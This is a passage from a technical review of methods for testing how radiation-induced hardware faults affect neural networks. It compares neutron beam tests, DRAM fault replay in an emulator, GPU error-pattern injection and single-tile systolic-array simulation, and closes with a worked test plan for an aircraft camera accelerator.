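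A more likely explanation is the hardware around the processor. The Cortex-A5 was the only processor on its chip, but the Cortex-A9 shared its chip with a second core, an FPGA and the circuits that connect them. The simulator modelled only the processor in both cases. Its crash predictions were fairly good for the A5, where the processor made up most of the exposed hardware, and poor for the A9, where it did not. The experimenter had the same control over the faults in both cases, so the loss of realism came from the hardware missing from the simulation.

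### How realistic is a beam?

The "Very High" exactness grade for radiation is fair only if the engineer is studying the effects of radiation. In their earlier comparison, Ruospo and colleagues also mention wear and ageing as causes of wrong predictions. A neutron beam aimed at a new chip does not reproduce ten years of wear, a manufacturing defect that escaped testing or a drop in the supply voltage. If a worn transistor holds a wire at 0, a stuck-at fault in a simulated circuit may represent that fault better than a neutron strike.

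Even in radiation tests, the particles have to match the environment. Neutrons suit tests of devices used in the atmosphere, but Ruospo and colleagues say that other environments require other sources, such as protons or heavy ions. The results also apply mainly to the device tested. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) reports that the error rate and fault model from a beam test depend significantly on the hardware.

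A very intense beam can also cause several harmful faults in one run, which would almost never happen in normal use. If these faults occur independently, with an average of m per run, the share of failed runs that contain more than one is

1 − m / (e^m − 1)

In the ResNet-50 test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, about half of the runs crashed or gave a wrong output, which corresponds to an m of about 0.7. At that rate, 31% of the failed runs would have contained at least two harmful faults. The true share is uncertain because one fault in the FPGA's configuration can spoil several runs in a row. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues and Bodmann and colleagues both kept errors below one per 1,000 runs, which reduces the share to 0.05%. This required at least 72 hours of beam time for each program and set-up in the first study and at least 100 in the second.

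Beam tests are still the best check on a fault model for radiation. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) argues that beam tests have statistical uncertainty but avoid the modelling inaccuracies of simulation. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* points out that in fault injection, the user and the tool define the faults and can place them only in accessible parts of the system. A beam that covers the whole chip has neither limit. Bodmann and colleagues could not have discovered from the simulator alone that it missed most of the Cortex-A9's crashes.

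A beam can also test whether injected faults take the same form as real ones. Bodmann and colleagues filled the processors' data caches with a known pattern, exposed them to neutrons and looked for changes. More than 95% of the errors were single bit flips, which supports the usual fault model for those caches. Arithmetic circuits need a separate test because gate-level simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggest that faults in these circuits usually corrupt more than one bit of a result.

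## Combining methods to gain control without losing realism

A beam test can supply the faults for a software campaign as well as check its results. Experimenters record the faults that particles cause in a chip, then inject the same faults into a software copy of the network, where they can choose when each fault occurs, inspect every layer and repeat the run. Methods can also be combined without a beam, by using a circuit simulator for the small part of the computation that contains the fault and ordinary software for the rest of the network. Both combinations assume that a result from one level still holds at the other.

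### Replaying faults from a memory chip

In *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021) began with a commercial 64-megabit DRAM chip without error correction. They exposed it to neutrons at ChipIR for about 45 hours before involving any neural network. In some tests, they wrote a known pattern, irradiated the chip and read the pattern back. In others, a program kept reading and writing the memory during the exposure. They found three types of fault.

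| Fault type | Effect | Cross-section | Rate at ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | one bit is wrong until the next write | 2.86 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit | 0.39 FIT per megabit |
| Stuck-at fault | one cell always returns the same value, temporarily or permanently | 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit | 0.20 FIT per megabit |
| Block error | up to 2,048 addresses return wrong words | 4.48 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² per chip | 0.58 FIT per chip |

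The researchers recorded 37 block errors, which they think come from a temporary malfunction in the circuits that read out a memory column.

They then built an emulator, a program that runs the network on an ordinary server and injects these faults. One thread of the program classifies images. A second thread waits for a random time, locks the memory, changes the chosen bits and releases the memory again. For bit flips and stuck-at faults, the expected number per run is

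σ × M × φ × t

where σ is the cross-section per bit, M the number of bits that the network uses, φ the flux and t the duration of the run. For block errors, the cross-section applies to the whole chip, so M drops out. The network was LeNet-5, trained on handwritten digits. When its weights were 32-bit floats, a run of 1,000 images in the beam would contain an average of 0.84 bit flips, 0.43 stuck-at faults and 0.32 block errors.

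The emulator places bit flips and stuck-at faults at random, but it replays the block errors exactly as the researchers recorded them. Each record lists the physical addresses, the affected bits and their wrong values. A parser matches each address to the weight or bias stored there, if any. Only 17 of the 37 block errors affected the parameters of the 32-bit version, but one of these corrupted almost a quarter of all the parameter bits.

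The replay greatly improves controllability and repeatability. Matana Luza and colleagues injected each block error at 50 different moments. The beam can't repeat a particular error, and even if it could, these tests would have taken about 2,250 hours. Observability improves too, because the emulator shows which parameters each error damages. Seven block errors made the 32-bit version misclassify every later image because they set exponent bits to 1, which produced invalid numbers that spread through the network. Four block errors had a similarly lasting effect on a 16-bit integer version, and only one did on an 8-bit integer version.

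Combining the measured fault rates with the emulator's results gives an estimated failure rate for each fault type. The 32-bit version occupies about 3.9 megabits, so bit flips occur in it at 1.5 FIT. One of 50 emulated runs with a single flip lost accuracy, which suggests a failure rate of about 0.03 FIT. Block errors occur at 0.58 FIT, and 7 of the 37 were disastrous, which gives 0.11 FIT. The comparison is rough because the bit-flip estimate rests on a single failure. Even so, a campaign that injected only bit flips would probably have missed most of the failures that start in this memory.

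### Comparing the replay with the beam

The same researchers also ran the three versions of LeNet-5 in the beam. The irradiated chip held only the weights and biases, and the processor and other memories were outside the beam. Some of the failures looked like those in the emulator. In one run, all the scores of the 32-bit version became invalid numbers, and in another, all the scores of the 16-bit version became zero. Replaying block errors in the emulator also produced both results.

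The match is good but indirect, because both of these runs stopped before the researchers could read back the memory, and only the outputs suggest that block errors were responsible. In a third run, the 32-bit version began to classify every image as "3". The emulator produced constant wrong answers only in the 16-bit version, and the readback after the run found no block error. A flipped exponent bit in the last layer is another possible cause.

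The published figures can also be used to check the number of failures. The expected numbers below come from the measured fault rates, the number of images classified in the beam, and the share of faults that did lasting damage in the emulator.

| Version of LeNet-5 | Images classified in the beam | Lasting failures expected | Lasting failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 44,370 | 3.4 | 4 |
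| 16-bit integer | 57,680 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 8-bit integer | 52,595 | 0.1 | 0 |

This is encouraging because the fault records came from exposures separate from the runs they were used to predict. But four observed failures are consistent with any expected number from about 1 to 10, so the check could reveal a tenfold error but not a twofold one. The table also leaves out four runs in which the accuracy of the 16-bit version changed only slightly. In one of these, a block error increased the accuracy from 99.3% to 99.5%.

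The replay assumes that the recorded faults represent those that will occur in use, but the recording may have missed some types of fault. A type that never appeared during exposure to 8 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre could still have a cross-section as high as 3 / (8 × 10¹¹), or 3.8 × 10⁻¹² cm², at 95% confidence. That corresponds to 0.05 FIT, almost half the rate of disastrous block errors. Faults in parts of the system that nobody characterised can be much more frequent. They may have caused the two sudden collapses that Nijsink and colleagues could not explain with injections calibrated to ODIN's synaptic memory.

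The assumption can also fail when the same memory holds different data. In an earlier test by Matana Luza and colleagues, the irradiated chip held all the program's data, including values that changed during the run, and the 8-bit version was the most affected. When the chip held only weights and biases, the 8-bit version was the only one that never lost accuracy, so a designer who applied this result to the first system would have chosen the most affected format.

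The cross-sections apply only to this model of memory chip. Another chip may organise its columns differently, which would change the shapes and sizes of its block errors. Reusing the method for that chip would therefore require new fault records.

### Error patterns for a GPU

A beam test on a GPU shows the pattern of wrong numbers in the output but not the fault that caused it. Researchers have therefore used circuit simulation to supply the error patterns and beam tests to check them.

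Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) reported the patterns in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*. They injected more than 1.5 million faults into FlexGripPlus, an open circuit model of a GPU, while it executed 12 common instructions. For every fault that corrupted a result, they recorded the size of the error and the number of threads affected. In most cases, about 24 bits of the result were wrong. When a fault in the scheduler corrupted results, it affected an average of 28 of the 32 threads in a group, because the scheduler controls the whole group.

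The researchers then used an extended version of NVBitFI to inject errors of these sizes into programs on a real GPU. For example, if the circuit simulation had shown an error of 100%, the tool doubled the instruction's result. This reduced the work from tens of years of circuit simulation to tens of hours. Injecting single bit flips instead would have underestimated the error rates of eight programs, two of them neural networks, by 18% on average and by up to 48%.

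*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares such patterns with neutron tests. It first describes tests of matrix multiplication, which makes up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks studied. The researchers classified each error by its shape in the output matrix, as a single wrong number, a row or column, a rectangle, or scattered numbers. Most neutron-induced errors affected more than one number. Injected bit flips always produced one wrong number, while errors injected into all 32 threads of a group mostly produced rectangles.

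The researchers then injected four types of error into the object detector YOLOv3, 2,000 times each: a single bit flip, a random value in one thread, random values in all 32 threads, and zeros in all 32 threads. The table shows the share of silent data corruptions that changed the detected objects. The beam results come directly from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from ratios it reports.

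| Source of the errors | YOLOv3 with 16-bit floats | YOLOv3 with 32-bit floats |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| All four error types combined | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single bit flips only | about 7% | about 3% |

The combined errors match the beam results far better than bit flips do, but two choices may have improved the match. First, the researchers made each error type a quarter of the injections without basing these proportions on measurements. Other proportions could have given a much worse match. With 32-bit floats, for example, the share would have been 50% if they had injected only random values into all 32 threads. Second, they injected errors only while YOLOv3 processed video frames that had already led to changed detections in the beam. Those frames may be unusually sensitive, which would raise the shares found by injection.

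This method again improves on a beam test in all three criteria. An experimenter can inject a scheduler-like error into a particular run, follow it through the layers and inject it again. The result depends on a modern GPU failing in the same way as the simulated one. FlexGripPlus reproduces Nvidia's G80, a much older design without the tensor cores that multiply matrices in newer GPUs. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that its error patterns represent the latest chips. The patterns also leave out errors in memory, which the researchers assume error correction will protect.

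### The choice of images

A realistic fault model can still give a misleading failure rate if the test images are unrepresentative. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) tested this with two vision transformers on GPUs in a neutron beam. They measured the network's confidence in each image as the difference between its two highest class probabilities. They compared the 32 correctly classified images with the lowest confidence, the 32 with the highest confidence, and random sets of 32.

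In the beam, the low-confidence images produced 7.79 times as many changed classifications as random images. Low-confidence images were also much more vulnerable under software injection, which changed the class in 51.3% of cases, compared with 1.49% for high-confidence images. The exact beam ratio is uncertain because the average fluence and the reported cross-sections imply only two to six changed classifications for each of the other sets, compared with about 27 for each low-confidence set.

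Combining the methods helps because a beam cannot test every image. Ahmadilivani and colleagues estimate that one hour of beam time for each of the 50,000 images in a standard validation set would take 5.7 years. Software can cover the whole set, and the beam can test a few groups of images that software predicts will behave differently. But testing only low-confidence images would exaggerate the failure rate, so each group's results must be weighted by how often such images occur in use.

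### Simulating one tile in circuit detail

When the circuit description is available, experimenters can generate realistic errors while the network runs, without preparing a library of patterns, but the simulation takes a long time. To check an analytical method, *Thales* (2022) simulated every possible single-bit flip in one small convolutional layer, which took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 processor-hours.

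Tonetto and colleagues review earlier tools that reduced fault-injection time. FIdelity imitates the effects of circuit faults in software but replaces the results of some control faults with random values. SAFFIRA describes a systolic array with equations, so it misses faults in control signals and wiring. SiFI-AI simulates the actual circuit only for the part of the program where the fault occurs, but the user has to add code to the circuit description for each target.

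Their own tool, ENFOR-SA, needs no such additions. PyTorch runs the network up to the chosen layer. The simulated array then multiplies one tile while a bit flips in one of the array's registers, and PyTorch uses the faulty result to compute the remaining layers.

Most of the speed comes from leaving out the rest of the chip, which made the simulation 569 times as fast on average across five array sizes. With an 8-by-8 array, multiplying one tile takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so injection campaigns on ten networks took 6% longer on average than injecting faults in software.

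Compared with software-level simulation, this improves controllability, because the experimenter can choose a register and a clock cycle inside the array. It also improves observability. Tonetto and colleagues could see, for example, that faults in weight registers near the left edge of the array were more likely to corrupt the layer's output. Weights move from left to right, so one damaged near the left edge passes through more elements and has more chances to meet a nonzero activation. Repeatability remains high, as it was in software.

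The tool's exact agreement with HDFIT suggests that it loses no accuracy within the array. But agreement between two simulators of the same circuit doesn't show whether the simulated faults occur in a real chip or how often faults hit each register.

The method assumes that the fault affects only the selected tile and that software computes everything else exactly as the chip would. These assumptions are reasonable for a brief bit flip in the array's arithmetic registers. They fail for a stuck-at fault, which can corrupt every tile that uses the damaged element. The simulator would then have to process all those tiles and would lose much of its speed advantage. The assumptions also fail if a fault stalls the flow of data or occurs in hardware outside the array.

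Changing the accelerator can also break the link. Tonetto and colleagues ran their injections on an array that keeps each sum in place while weights and activations move. An array that keeps the weights in place reuses a damaged weight differently, so the experimenter has to repeat the campaign on that design.

### A test plan for one accelerator

Suppose a company is developing an aircraft camera that classifies images with an 8-bit network. A small processor controls the 16-by-16 systolic array that does the multiplications. A commercial memory chip without error correction holds the weights. The company has the circuit description of its accelerator but not of the memory chip. It could divide the work as follows.

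| Step | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which layers, bits and images are most sensitive? | Software-level simulation |
| 2 | What errors do faults in the accelerator cause? | Simulation of single tiles, plus a smaller campaign on the complete circuit |
| 3 | Which faults do neutrons cause, and how often? | Beam tests of the memory chip and the accelerator separately |
| 4 | Which protection prevents the most failures? | Replay of the recorded faults and simulated errors |
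| 5 | Is the predicted failure rate correct? | Beam test of the complete camera |

The software campaign comes first because it needs only the trained network. Before starting, the company should decide what counts as a failure and choose images with both high and low confidence. The results help direct the later tests.

The company has to finish the second step before it manufactures the chip, while protecting a register is still cheap. Single-tile simulation can cover the array with millions of injections. The company also needs to run a separate campaign on the complete circuit, with monitors between the stages, because only that campaign can reveal stalled data and faults in the control logic. It should keep the results of different simulations separate. When Ahmadilivani and colleagues examined one type of matrix-multiplication unit at several levels, 64% of faults corrupted the output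 in a logic simulation but only 5% did in an emulated circuit.

The company can test the memory chip in a beam at the same time, since it is already on sale. Storing known patterns in the chip will reveal the fault types and their cross-sections, as it did for Matana Luza and colleagues. The company can measure the accelerator's own rates only once it has the first chips. It can then measure the accelerator's parts separately by running small programs that each repeat a single operation. In their earlier GPU predictions, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues had each thread repeat one arithmetic operation 100 million times between checks, so that almost all errors came from the unit under test.

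In the fourth step, the company multiplies each part's fault rate by the probability that a fault there causes a failure, and adds up the results. It also replays the same stored fault list with and without each protection. For example, if block errors in memory dominate, simple error correction may not help much, because these errors can corrupt several bits of a word at once. A checksum for each layer's weights, with a clean copy to reload, might work better.

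The company should write down its prediction before the final beam test. Suppose it expects 20 FIT for wrong classes and 10 FIT for crashes at ground level. ChipIR's beam is about 1.4 billion times as intense as the natural flux, so five hours should produce about 138 wrong classes and 69 crashes. At 20 milliseconds per image, that is fewer than one failure per 4,000 images, so two independent faults are unlikely to combine in one inference.

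If the test produces 150 wrong classes, the result is consistent with the prediction, since chance could easily explain a difference of 12. If it also produces 400 crashes instead of 69, the model lacks an important source of crashes. The company should then use the measured crash rate in its safety calculations and expose the processor and the accelerator separately to find where the extra crashes begin. It can still use the replay to compare protections against wrong classes, but it will need another beam test to evaluate a protection against crashes until the model includes their cause.
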